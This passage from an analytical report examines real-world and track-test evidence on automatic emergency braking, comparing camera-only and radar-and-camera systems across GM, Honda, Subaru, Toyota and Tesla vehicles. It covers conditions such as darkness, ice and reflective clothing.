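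AEB's effectiveness also varied a lot around the average. It was less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, at junctions and on roads with low speed limits. It reduced crashes less for full-size pickups, and the study found no statistically significant reduction for the heaviest ones. Among other vehicles, effectiveness fell by about 4 percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds of rated weight. AEB was also less effective at preventing crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries than into cars. The samples were small, but the software may recognise these vehicles less reliably.

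Limits in sensing could explain some of these patterns, such as the weaker results in the dark and with unusual vehicles. But a heavy pickup may also take longer to stop, and a wet road lengthens stopping distance whatever sensors the car has. The study examined each condition separately, so it could not fully distinguish between overlapping causes such as rain and wet roads.

### Injuries

A system that prevented only minor bumps could halve the number of crashes without protecting many people. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) looked at this in November, using the same data divided by the worst injury that police recorded:

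| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The study compared each group with the same control crashes, regardless of the injuries involved. Comparing serious crashes only with other serious crashes would have been misleading, because AEB can turn a serious crash into a minor one by slowing the car before impact. The results include both crashes that AEB prevented and crashes it made less severe, which can't be separated in the data.

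The reduction is larger for crashes with moderate injuries or worse than for all crashes, as expected if slowing the car prevents injuries even when it does not prevent the collision. But the reduction is smallest for serious and fatal crashes. PARTS suggests that these more often involve very high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances that AEB was not designed for. High speeds make collisions harder to avoid because doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance. There were too few fatal crashes for a stable estimate for deaths alone.

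Police officers rather than doctors judged how severe these injuries were, so some crashes will be misclassified. The study is still good evidence that AEB prevents many injuries and that its benefit extends well beyond minor collisions.

### Ice, curves and older drivers

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB were overrepresented in crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and with older drivers. This does not show that AEB makes such crashes more likely.

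The study began with about 495,000 cars that had hit the vehicle ahead and calculated the share that had AEB in each set of conditions. The share was 20.6% on dry roads and 30.5% on ice or frost. "Overrepresented" means only that the share was higher than average, not that cars with AEB crashed more often than cars without it.

The control crashes make this clear. On ice or frost, 36.0% of the cars hit from behind had AEB, so cars with AEB still made up a smaller share of the striking cars than of the cars on the road. The last column below applies the odds-ratio calculation to the study's published percentages, without any adjustment:

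| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Driver aged 14 to 24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |

Cars with AEB did better than cars without it in every row. The benefit looks smaller on ice, on curves and for older drivers, but these figures are unadjusted, so they are not reliable estimates of effectiveness. Unadjusted reductions can be well above adjusted ones, as the 58% for all conditions in the January study was. Snowy states may also have different proportions of cars with AEB, which PARTS says could explain part of the winter result.

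The share of striking cars is a poor guide to AEB's effectiveness by itself. Drivers aged 75 or over are more likely to own a car with AEB (44.5% in the control column), so they would be overrepresented among striking cars with AEB even if the system worked equally well for everyone. The January study provides better evidence because it estimated effectiveness by age after adjustment. It found a reduction of 52.3% for drivers under 25 and 35.3% for those aged 75 or over. Older drivers do seem to benefit less, though nobody has established why.

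Even a real loss of effectiveness on ice would be little evidence about AEB's sensors. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop on a dry road if it brakes at 0.7 g. On ice, where it may brake at only 0.1 g, it needs about 92 metres. A system that begins braking 1.5 seconds before impact, 20 metres from the obstacle, would prevent the crash on the dry road but not the one on ice, even with perfect sensors. Adding radar would help only if it let the car brake much earlier. Ice, frost, snow and slush together accounted for little more than 1% of the striking crashes, so they barely affect the 49% average.

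### Pedestrians

The evidence for pedestrian AEB is weaker and less consistent. The January 2025 PARTS study found 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs. The confidence interval was 3% to 14%. The injury study later found a similar reduction of 10% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

IIHS had found a much larger effect three years earlier. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. In the study, Jessica Cicchino compared identical models with and without pedestrian AEB, adjusting for headlight quality and the driver's age and sex. Cars with the feature had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that caused injury.

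Several differences could explain the gap between 9% and 27%. IIHS counted only pedestrians, while PARTS included cyclists and others whom some systems were not built to detect. PARTS had over ten times as many crashes, which reduces the role of chance, but it compared a much more varied set of vehicles. Its raw counts give a reduction of 26%, but adjusting for other differences between the cars and their drivers removed most of that. Because the adjustment is much larger than the remaining effect, a modest error in it could change the result substantially. Together, the two studies support a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

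Cicchino also had details of the lighting, speed limit and crash type for nearly 650 cases. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

The result for unlit roads matters because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. It is also the most relevant to the argument about sensors, since darkness affects cameras but not radar. However, Cicchino's study covered cars with various sensors and did not report separate results for each type. Many of these cars probably had radar, so radar evidently did not guarantee good performance in the dark. As the previous section explained, radar adds little if the software brakes only for pedestrians the camera has confirmed.

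The finding has other limits. Dividing 650 crashes by lighting leaves small groups, which can easily hide a modest benefit. PARTS studied many more crashes and detected no difference in effectiveness between light and dark, though it warned that its sample might still have been too small to find one. The cars IIHS studied are also now at least six years old. IIHS introduced a night-time test in response to the study, and its researchers already thought that some newer cars did better in the dark.

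### Why insurance claims show smaller effects

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, studies insurance claims instead of police reports, and its figures are usually much lower than 49%. In its 2023 summary of research on crash-avoidance features, which PARTS cites, the largest reduction in claims for injuries to other people was 24%.

The two kinds of study can find different effects without contradicting each other because they count different crashes. PARTS counts only the type that AEB is designed to prevent. HLDI has to count claims from all crashes, including scrapes in car parks and collisions at junctions, because insurers' data do not identify the type of crash. If a quarter of claims for damage to other people's property came from running into the vehicle ahead, and AEB halved those crashes but prevented no others, the total number of these property claims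 would fall by 12.5%.

The measured effect of AEB also depends on the type of insurance claim. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) analysed 11.3 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for a year). Cars with only front AEB and forward collision warning had 13% fewer claims for property damage, which covers harm the driver causes to other people's vehicles and belongings, but only 2.6% fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the driver's own car. Collision insurance also pays when a driver hits a wall or slides into a ditch, and AEB prevents few of those crashes.

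Some of the gap between the two kinds of study could also come from crashes that AEB made milder. If AEB slows a car enough to turn a serious collision into a dented bumper, the drivers may not call the police, but the owner of the dented car may still make a claim. The crash would then count in the insurance data but be missing from the PARTS data, as if AEB had prevented it.

Claims data include many crashes that never reach the police, and HLDI can measure claims per insured vehicle year without control crashes. HLDI adjusts for the driver's age, sex and marital status, and for where the owner keeps the car. But it does not have each car's mileage, so a group of cars that people drive less will look safer.

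The Mazda study also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one feature. HLDI compared six bundles, from the basic one to a package that added pedestrian detection, ACC, automatic high beams, lane assistance, a drowsiness alert and automatic braking in reverse. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that property damage claims fell by 13% with the basic bundle and 39% with the fullest. Claims for injuries to other people fell by 9% and 21%, but the second figure was not statistically significant because only 2% of the insured vehicle years came from cars with the fullest bundle.

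Some of the extra features clearly add protection, though not necessarily all of them. Automatic braking in reverse made one of the largest differences, because low-speed incidents in car parks make up most insurance claims. But the cars with more features were also newer, and Mazda had improved the older features in the meantime. Part of the increase from 13% to 39% therefore comes from better versions of the same AEB, and the study cannot show how much.

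The sensors changed as well. Mazda's earlier AEB used a radar or laser sensor, with a forward-facing camera on some models. The 2018 version used a camera to detect vehicles and pedestrians, and most cars that had it also had a radar for ACC. The software, the list of features and the age of the cars all changed too, and HLDI did not set out to separate the effect of the sensors from these. The larger reduction in claims therefore may not be due to adding a camera to a radar.

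### One average for every type of sensor

All of these studies compare cars that have AEB with cars that do not. They pool camera-only AEB with fusion AEB, and the November 2025 study by PARTS lists this among its limitations. An average reduction of 49% is compatible with very different answers to the question of whether radar helps. Suppose that fusion AEB accounts for 70% of the driving done by equipped cars and camera-only AEB for the rest. Each of these combinations gives the same average:

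| Reduction with fusion AEB | Reduction with camera-only AEB | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 49% |
| 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 46% | 56% | 49% |

The improvement from 46% to 52% also doesn't show whether changes in sensors helped, because carmakers rewrote their software and extended the range of speeds at which AEB works over the same years. The weaker results in rain and darkness might come mainly from camera-only cars, or equally from cars with every type of sensor setup.

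Outsiders also cannot work out the answer by comparing manufacturers, because PARTS does not publish results by make. To keep its members anonymous, it requires each vehicle class in its results to include models from at least three carmakers. Tesla was not among the nine companies that supplied data for the 2025 studies, although NHTSA now lists it as a member. However, a series of studies of General Motors cars has directly compared AEB systems with different sensors.

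## Camera-only against radar-and-camera braking on the road

General Motors (GM) has sold large numbers of Buicks, Cadillacs, Chevrolets and GMCs that brake automatically using only a camera, and large numbers that use a radar, either alone or with a camera. GM knows which system each car had when it left the factory, so researchers can compare the two types within one manufacturer. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) has made this comparison with GM for several years, and its studies are the best evidence so far on whether fusion AEB prevents more crashes than camera-only AEB.

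### The GM studies

Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020*, compared equipment records for 10.9 million vehicles with police reports from 14 states and found 635,712 matches. Like PARTS, they used quasi-induced exposure, with crashes in which the vehicle was hit from behind as the controls. They adjusted for 13 factors, including the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and the year of the crash.

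They put the vehicles into four groups. One had no system for preventing frontal crashes, and another had a camera that warned the driver but did not brake. The other two had camera-only AEB and fusion AEB, and both of these also warned the driver. The table shows their crash counts and their adjusted results, along with the reduction that the raw counts alone would give:

| System | Striking crashes | Control crashes | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction |
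|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,949 | 57,713 | – | – |
| Camera warning only | 9,408 | 18,635 | 23% | 20% |
| Camera-only AEB | 4,981 | 14,122 | 46% | 40% |
| Fusion AEB | 2,074 | 6,205 | 49% | 45% |

Either type of AEB prevented at least twice as many crashes as a warning alone. Fusion AEB reduced crashes causing at least a minor injury by 58%, and camera-only AEB reduced them by 55%.

UMTRI has repeated the analysis as GM has supplied more data. The studies of model years 2013 to 2015 and 2013 to 2017 had no separate group for camera-only AEB. In the second of these, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Production Active Safety*, reported a 46% reduction for AEB as a whole, which the 2022 report lists as a result for radar and fusion systems. Camera-only AEB first has its own estimate in the study of model years 2013 to 2019.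 After the 2022 report came Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*, with 11.2 million vehicles. These are the three sets of results that separate the sensors:

| Model years | Fusion AEB, all crashes | Camera-only AEB, all crashes | Fusion AEB, injury crashes | Camera-only AEB, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2019 | 45% | 38% | 58% | 53% |
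| 2013–2020 | 45% | 40% | 58% | 55% |
| 2017–2021 | 49% | 40% | 57% | 53% |

Fusion AEB did better in every comparison. These results are weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because the first two studies share most of their cars and the third covers four of the same model years. The first study also defined injury crashes more loosely by including possible injuries, though it counted only injuries to people in the GM vehicle.

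The eighth study in the series covers about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. UMTRI's summary gives a single result for AEB, a 57% reduction in rear-end striking crashes with injuries, and the announcement by GM (2026) also treats AEB as one feature. The reduction is about what fusion AEB achieved in the earlier studies and slightly more than camera-only AEB did. Camera-only AEB has probably closed much of the gap if most of the newer cars had only a camera, but the figure adds little if most had radar. Neither source gives the proportions.

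### The size of the difference

If cars without any frontal system would run into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times, cars with camera-only AEB would do so 600 times. Cars with fusion AEB would do so 550 times according to the 2022 report, or 510 times according to the study of model years 2017 to 2021. Fusion AEB therefore prevents about 8% to 15% of the crashes that still happen with camera-only AEB. Camera-only AEB achieves between 80% and 90% of the total reduction that fusion AEB does.

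A difference of this size still matters across a whole country. US police recorded almost 2.4 million rear-end crashes in 2016, when few cars had AEB, according to *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018). If every car had the more effective type of AEB instead of the other, an extra 5 percentage points of crash reduction would prevent about 120,000 more crashes a year, and an extra 9 points about 216,000 more.

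Leslie and colleagues compared each type of AEB with no system, but their counts also allow a direct comparison between the two types. Cars with fusion AEB had 2,074 striking crashes and 6,205 control crashes, a ratio of 0.334. Cars with camera-only AEB had 4,981 striking crashes and 14,122 control crashes, a ratio of 0.353. The odds ratio is 0.95, so fusion cars had about 5% lower odds of a striking crash than camera-only cars.

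The standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is the square root of 1/2,074 + 1/6,205 + 1/4,981 + 1/14,122, or 0.030, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 1.01 for the odds ratio. On the raw counts, fusion cars could have had anywhere from 11% fewer striking crashes than camera-only cars to 1% more, so chance could account for the whole difference.

The adjusted results suggest a slightly larger advantage. Reductions of 45% and 40% correspond to odds ratios of 0.55 and 0.60, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.92. Because the published figures are rounded, the true quotient could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.93. If the adjusted comparison were as precise as the raw one, its interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.97 and would rule out equal performance. Adjustment usually makes a comparison less precise, though, because the model also estimates many other effects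 from the same crashes. The standard error would need to be about 50% larger for the interval to include 1. A real difference between the two groups of cars is therefore more likely than not, but the 2022 report doesn't establish it firmly.

The difference appears larger in the study of model years 2017 to 2021, where the ratio is 0.85 (0.51 divided by 0.60). But that study's estimate for warning-only systems was 14%, compared with 20% in the 2022 report. Including different cars and crashes can evidently change an estimate by several points, which is a reason for caution because the gap between fusion and camera-only AEB is only 5 to 9 points.

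The results for injury crashes are too imprecise to be of much use. The same division gives 0.93 for the 2022 report and 0.91 for the later one, so fusion AEB appears to prevent 7% to 9% of the injury crashes that remain with camera-only AEB. But the 2022 analysis had only 5,885 injury crashes across all four groups. If these were split among the groups in the same proportions as all crashes, about 220 involved fusion AEB and 540 camera-only AEB. With so few, a measured ratio of 0.93 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from roughly 0.80 to 1.10.

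The GM data do not compare sensors for pedestrian crashes. The 2022 report found 23% fewer frontal pedestrian crashes in cars with pedestrian AEB, a result that barely reached statistical significance. The equipped cars had only 79 of these crashes, so if half of those cars had fusion AEB and half had camera-only AEB, a true difference of 30% between them would probably go undetected.

### What else differed between the cars

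Even if the gap is not due to chance, radar may not be the cause. GM's two groups of cars differed in several other ways, some of which could easily produce an 8% difference.

In the 2022 report, camera-only AEB operated only below 50 mph, a limit set by GM that could explain the whole gap between the two types. Suppose that both types prevent 45% of crashes below that speed, and that above it the camera-only cars have just a warning, which prevents 20%. If a fifth of the crashes happened above 50 mph, the camera-only average would fall to 40%. If the warning prevented no crashes, the average would fall to 40% with only one crash in nine above 50 mph.

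Leslie and colleagues found no significant effect of the road's speed limit on the difference between the two types. They suggest this may be because most rear-end striking crashes happen on slower roads. The check is also weak, because a posted limit is a poor measure of how fast a car was going. A driver who runs into the back of a queue on a road with a 70 mph limit, for example, may have been doing 30.

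GM may have had to limit the speed at which its camera system worked because the camera's range was short. Cicchino reports that on GM cars from model years 2013 to 2015, the camera used for warnings detected vehicles up to 60 metres ahead, while the AEB systems with radar detected them up to about 110 metres ahead. At 67 mph, a car that first detects a stationary vehicle at 60 metres is 2 seconds from hitting it and must immediately brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is close to the limit of its tyres on a dry road. From 110 metres, 4.1 metres per second squared is enough. At 30 mph, a car can stop within 60 metres by braking gently. If limited range was the reason for the 50 mph cut-off, the better result for fusion AEB partly reflects its sensors. But the comparison is with GM's camera of that period, and another maker's camera might have a longer range.

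The cars in Cicchino's study that used radar to detect the vehicle ahead also had more features, because they all came with ACC as well as AEB. ACC keeps a gap to the car ahead, so AEB is less likely to be needed. If ACC prevented some crashes by itself, the quasi-induced exposure estimate would include them in the benefit of fusion AEB. The size of this effect is uncertain because drivers use ACC mostly on open roads, where they spend less time close behind other cars. A later section covers ACC's effect on crash risk.

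Leslie and colleagues also estimated each system's effect by vehicle type and found that camera-only AEB worked less well in larger vehicles. In saloon cars it nearly matched fusion AEB, with a reduction of around 47%. The overall figures for the two systems therefore depend partly on which vehicles had them.

Suppose, for example, that fusion and camera-only AEB work equally well, and that each prevents 47% of crashes in saloons and 33% in pickups. If half the vehicles with camera-only AEB are pickups, its average is 40%. If only one in seven vehicles with fusion AEB is a pickup, its average is 45%. These averages match the headline figures from the 2022 report, even though the example assumes no difference between the sensors. The standard adjustment for vehicle type does not prevent this, because it accounts for pickups having more or fewer striking crashes in general, but not for AEB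 being less effective in them.

The actual results fit this example only in part, because fusion AEB performed more consistently across vehicle types. Radar may be particularly useful in heavy vehicles, which need to start braking sooner. GM may also have fitted fusion AEB to different large vehicles, such as luxury SUVs instead of work trucks. Leslie and colleagues found the pattern hard to explain, partly because warning-only systems showed a different pattern, and left it out of their main estimates.

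Buyers of the two systems may also have differed. GM offered the early radar systems as options, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully. This is a more serious problem here than in comparisons of cars with and without AEB, because the difference is much smaller. Careful driving is unlikely to account for a 45% reduction, but if buyers of fusion AEB were 8% less likely to hit the car ahead anyway, fusion and camera-only AEB would be equally effective. The 2022 report adjusts for the vehicle model and for the driver's age in three broad bands, the middle one running from 25 to 64. It has no information about income or why someone bought a more expensive version of the same model.

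Other differences would hide some of radar's benefit. GM introduced camera-only AEB later, so the cars that had it were newer on average, and AEB has improved over time. The fusion group includes cars from as early as 2013. When UMTRI's later study dropped the model years before 2017, the reduction for fusion AEB rose from 45% to 49% while camera-only AEB stayed at 40%, as expected if the oldest radar systems had lowered the average. The change in the warning-only estimate between the two reports makes this explanation less certain.

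The fusion group also includes cars with radar and no camera, whose results don't measure the benefit of redundancy. If a third of the group had radar-only AEB that prevented 35% of crashes, the rest would need to prevent 50% for the group to average 45%. The true advantage of having both sensors would then be 10 points, twice the published gap. If the radar-only cars did better than the others, the true advantage would be smaller than the published gap. Neither GM report gives the number of radar-only cars.

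The date of the crashes affects the raw comparison. Among GM vehicles in general, the odds that a vehicle in a rear-end crash was the striking one rose by 63% between 2012 and 2021. The reason is unclear, but Leslie and colleagues suggest that the spread of AEB in other people's cars could explain it, by making GM vehicles less likely to be hit from behind. The odds rose by 18% between 2018 and 2020 alone, so cars that crashed mostly in 2020 would look 18% worse than cars that crashed mostly in 2018, even with identical brakes. Because camera-only AEB is newer, this trend probably made it look worse in the raw counts. Yet the adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, so other adjustments must have widened it. The small remaining difference depends on several large corrections, and a modest error in any of them could change it a lot.

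GM's involvement in the 2022 report is a smaller concern for comparing the two types of AEB than for judging whether AEB works. The company paid for the report, supplied the equipment records and helped to define the crash types, and three of the five authors worked for it. GM had a reason to want AEB to look effective, but it sold both types and had no obvious reason to favour one. Cicchino's study, which IIHS funded, also supports the estimate for fusion AEB. It also used GM's equipment records, but it measured crashes per insured vehicle year and found 43% fewer rear-end striking crashes in GM cars whose AEB used radar. The equipped cars had only 236 of these crashes, so the result was compatible with a reduction of anywhere from roughly a quarter to 57%. The study had no cars with camera-only AEB to compare.

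The GM studies make it likely that GM's package of radar, ACC and higher-speed AEB prevented somewhat more rear-end crashes than its camera-only system did. They are much weaker evidence that adding radar to an otherwise identical car would have the same effect.

### Honda, Subaru and Toyota

Studies of other manufacturers are older or less detailed, and none compares the two types of AEB in the same model. The nearest is a comparison of two Honda warning systems, which HLDI studied using insurance claims. Most Honda Accords with forward collision warning used a camera behind the windscreen, but the most expensive version, the Touring, used radar. IIHS's *Evidence continues to mount in favor of front crash prevention* (2015) reports the results, along with those for Subaru's EyeSight, which uses stereo cameras and brakes automatically:

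| System | What it does | Property damage claims | Claims for injuries to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, camera | Warns | 12% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Honda, radar | Warns | 16% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Subaru, stereo cameras | Warns and brakes | 15% fewer | 35% fewer |

Each figure compares cars that had the system with similar cars from the same manufacturer that did not. Hondas with radar had about 5% fewer property damage claims and 16% fewer injury claims than those with the camera. The differences are in the same direction as in the GM studies, and the one for property damage is about the same size. But the comparison has the same weakness, because the Touring also had ACC and its buyers had chosen the most expensive Accord. The radar cars also cost more to repair. Their average collision claim was $522 higher than for cars without the system, probably because the radar sits in the front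 grille, where a crash is likely to damage it.

Subaru's camera system did almost as well as Honda's radar, although Subaru's system brakes for the driver and Honda's only gave a warning. This doesn't show that cameras are worse, because the two results come from different cars with different drivers, and HLDI counts claims from all kinds of crash. In the same set of studies, an early Volvo system that used a laser sensor and worked only up to 19 mph reduced claims by between 15% and 29%, depending on the type of insurance. IIHS noted that some of the benefits varied between manufacturers for unclear reasons. Differences of a few percentage points between makes therefore don't show which sensor is better.

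The Subaru results do show that a system without radar can prevent many crashes on real roads. It also seems to protect pedestrians. IIHS's *Subaru crash avoidance system cuts pedestrian crashes* describes another HLDI study, in which cars with EyeSight had 35% fewer insurance claims that probably involved pedestrians. Insurers' data do not record whether the injured person was on foot, so HLDI counted injury claims with no matching claim for vehicle damage. HLDI had previously found that such claims tend to involve pedestrians or cyclists.

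That reduction is larger than the 27% that IIHS found for pedestrian AEB across several makes, although the two studies counted different things. It is evidence that pedestrian AEB can be useful without radar. But Subaru uses stereo cameras, so its record is a less reliable guide to how well a single camera performs.

Toyota's experience also shows that AEB can improve a good deal without a new type of sensor. Hasegawa, Suzuki and Matsuzaki (2025), in *Advanced Safety Technology Evolution Its Traffic Accident Reduction Analysis (Second Report)*, used a year of insurance data to calculate accident rates for Toyota and Lexus cars. Cars with the third generation of Toyota Safety Sense, the company's driver-assistance package, had fewer rear-end collisions than those with earlier generations. Both the second and third generations combine a single camera with radar, so the improvement between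 them must come from better versions of the same parts, better software or differences between the cars and their drivers.

Software improvements complicate comparisons between camera-only and radar-and-camera AEB. If a new generation of software reduced the remaining crashes by 10% and radar reduced them by only 8%, a manufacturer's latest camera-only system would beat its previous radar-and-camera system. A study that compares systems of different ages will therefore measure progress in software along with the difference in sensors.

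### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla's removal of radar was close to a natural experiment, because it divided similar cars into two groups without buyers choosing between them. In May 2021, Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, and the Model S and Model X followed in 2022. A Model 3 bought in summer 2021 had the same body, motors and brakes as one bought that spring, but cameras were its only forward sensors for AEB. Buyers could not pay extra to keep the radar, which avoids the main problems with the GM and Honda comparisons, where radar came with a more expensive version of the car.

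Removing radar first affected the cars' safety ratings. On its website, NHTSA stopped marking the cars without radar as having forward collision warning and automatic braking, two of the safety features it recommends. IIHS withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award from them, and the magazine Consumer Reports stopped listing the Model 3 as a Top Pick. All three acted because their ratings were based on cars with radar and they had not yet tested the new version, not because they had found that it performed badly.

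IIHS and Consumer Reports restored their endorsements within weeks, after testing the camera-only car. In IIHS's test against a stationary dummy car, the Model 3 earned the top rating, "superior," both with radar and without it. IIHS's award also required one of the top two ratings in a daytime test with pedestrian dummies.

These results show that the camera-only system met the standard of the time, but the standard was too easy to show much about radar. The car-to-car test ran at 12 and 25 mph, in good conditions, against a target directly ahead. IIHS had already reported in 2015 that Subaru's camera system avoided the collision at both speeds and earned a perfect score. If good systems of either type can get full marks, equal ratings do not mean equal performance. Any benefit from radar should appear mainly at higher speeds, in poor visibility or when the camera has made a mistake, and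 the test included none of these.

Crash or insurance data from before and after the change would be much more informative, but no published study appears to make this comparison. Tesla publishes the average number of miles its cars travel between crashes, but does not separate cars built with radar from those built without it.

Researchers could attempt such a study. Cicchino reports that HLDI's database covers about 85% of insured passenger vehicles in the United States, so it should include most of the Teslas built before and after the change. The main obstacle is that a reliable answer would require many crashes. Suppose that removing radar makes an 8% difference, as the GM results suggest, and that cars have three control crashes for every striking crash. Researchers would then need about 2,800 striking crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Cicchino's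 study, GM cars with AEB had 2.9 striking crashes per 1,000 insured vehicle years. At that rate, a group of 100,000 Teslas would take almost ten years to reach 2,800.

Including Model 3s from 2018 to 2020 would give more crashes to analyze, but the cars changed in other ways over those years, and the pandemic changed the amount of traffic. When Tesla removed the radar, it also temporarily limited some of its partial automation features, lowering the top speed for automatic steering to 75 mph and increasing the minimum following distance. A fall in crashes in the summer of 2021 could therefore have come from longer following distances rather than from the cameras.

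Tesla regularly updates its cars' software over the internet, which also makes the two groups harder to separate. A car built with radar in 2020 may now brake using the same program as one built without it. Musk's statement that Tesla turned off its radars implies that many of the older cars no longer use the sensor. A study that classified cars only by when they were built would count these as having radar, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Researchers would need to know when each car received the update, and only Tesla has that information.

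Drivers' complaints to NHTSA about false braking also provide evidence on the effects of removing radar, and a later section examines them. They can't replace the missing crash study, because the change could affect false braking and missed hazards differently.

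## What track tests show

On a test track, engineers can test every car against the same hazard at the same speed and in the same light. This removes the differences in drivers, roads and mileage that make the GM results hard to interpret. Researchers can also test rare situations, such as a pedestrian on an unlit road, without waiting for enough crashes to happen.

In its 2024 comparison of older and newer cars, AAA drove each car towards a soft dummy car built to resemble a real one to both cameras and radar. Instruments recorded the car's position and speed 100 times a second, and a sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver had not braked. AAA repeated any run in which the speed was more than 1 mph off target.

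Most tests include only a few runs per car, which limits their precision. A car that fails 45% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing five runs in a row, so a perfect score in five runs is weak evidence of reliability. More runs would give a more precise estimate of that car's failure rate but no information about other models with the same sensors.

Track tests also don't measure how often each situation occurs on real roads. Suppose a camera-only car avoids 95% of collisions by day and 40% in the dark, while a fusion car avoids 90% and 70%. If a tenth of hazards occur in the dark, the camera-only car avoids 89.5% of collisions overall and the fusion car 88%. If two-fifths occur in the dark, the camera-only car avoids 73% and the fusion car 82%. With the same track results, either car could avoid more collisions overall, depending on where and when people drive.

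### Eight SUVs in the dark

While IIHS was designing its night-time pedestrian rating, its engineers ran the existing daytime test in full darkness with eight small SUVs, once on high beams and once on low beams. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), which also reported that pedestrian AEB made no difference on unlit roads, gives the results by type of sensor:

| Sensors | Cars | Result in the dark |
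|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Toyota C-HR, Ford Bronco Sport | Best of the eight |
| Camera and radar | Honda CR-V, Volvo XC40, Hyundai Venue | Similar to the camera-only cars |
| Two cameras | Subaru Forester | Similar to the Honda, Volvo and Hyundai |
| One camera | Chevrolet Trailblazer | Similar to the Honda, Volvo and Hyundai |
| Radar only | Volkswagen Taos | Same as by day, when it was the worst |

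David Aylor, who manages active safety testing at IIHS, concluded that "there was no single type of technology that got better results". Five of the eight cars had both a camera and radar, including the two best. If the sensors made no difference, there would still be a 36% chance that the top two cars both came from that group. The two worst cars on low beams, the CR-V and the XC40, also had both sensors.

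Headlights didn't explain the results either. The CR-V and XC40 had good headlights, while the C-HR did better than every other car on low beams even when IIHS tested a version with poor headlights.

The Taos's poor daytime result suggests that radar alone was not very good at recognising pedestrians. The other seven cars' ratings generally fell from "superior", IIHS's top rating, in daylight to "advanced" at night with high beams and "basic" with low beams. Darkness does not weaken a radar echo, so the fusion cars that got worse must have been relying heavily on their cameras.

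### Reflective clothing

A later IIHS experiment provides more direct evidence of this reliance on cameras, because it changed the pedestrian's appearance and kept the rest of the scene the same. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h (25 mph) as an adult dummy crossed the road from either side. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 had a camera and radar, and the Subaru Forester had only stereo cameras.

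The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. These strips help human drivers recognise walking people by their pattern of movement. The researchers also varied the lighting at the crossing from none to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, after slowing by more than 80%. These percentages are not estimates of how often the cars would hit real pedestrians, because they depend on the mix of clothing and lighting that the researchers chose. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, where 100% means that the car stopped in time. These are the results without street lighting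 and at 20 lux:

| Clothing | Lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Low beams only | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | High beams only | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black | Low beams and 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | Low beams only | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | Low beams and 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | Low beams only | 0% | 53% | 100% |
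| Reflective jacket | Low beams and 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | Low beams only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | Low beams and 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With 20 lux of lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips. The strips greatly change a person's appearance on camera but should barely change the radar echo. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human figure. If so, the radar did not make up for the misread camera image.

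One possible explanation is that the cars follow the "both" rule and brake for a pedestrian only if the camera confirms one. A system that merges its data can behave much the same if it gives the camera enough weight. In the earlier example of merged data, the odds of a hazard started at 1 to 10,000 and the radar echo multiplied them by 400. Suppose the camera image is ten times as likely when there is no pedestrian as when there is one. The combined odds are then 1 to 250, and the car does not brake.

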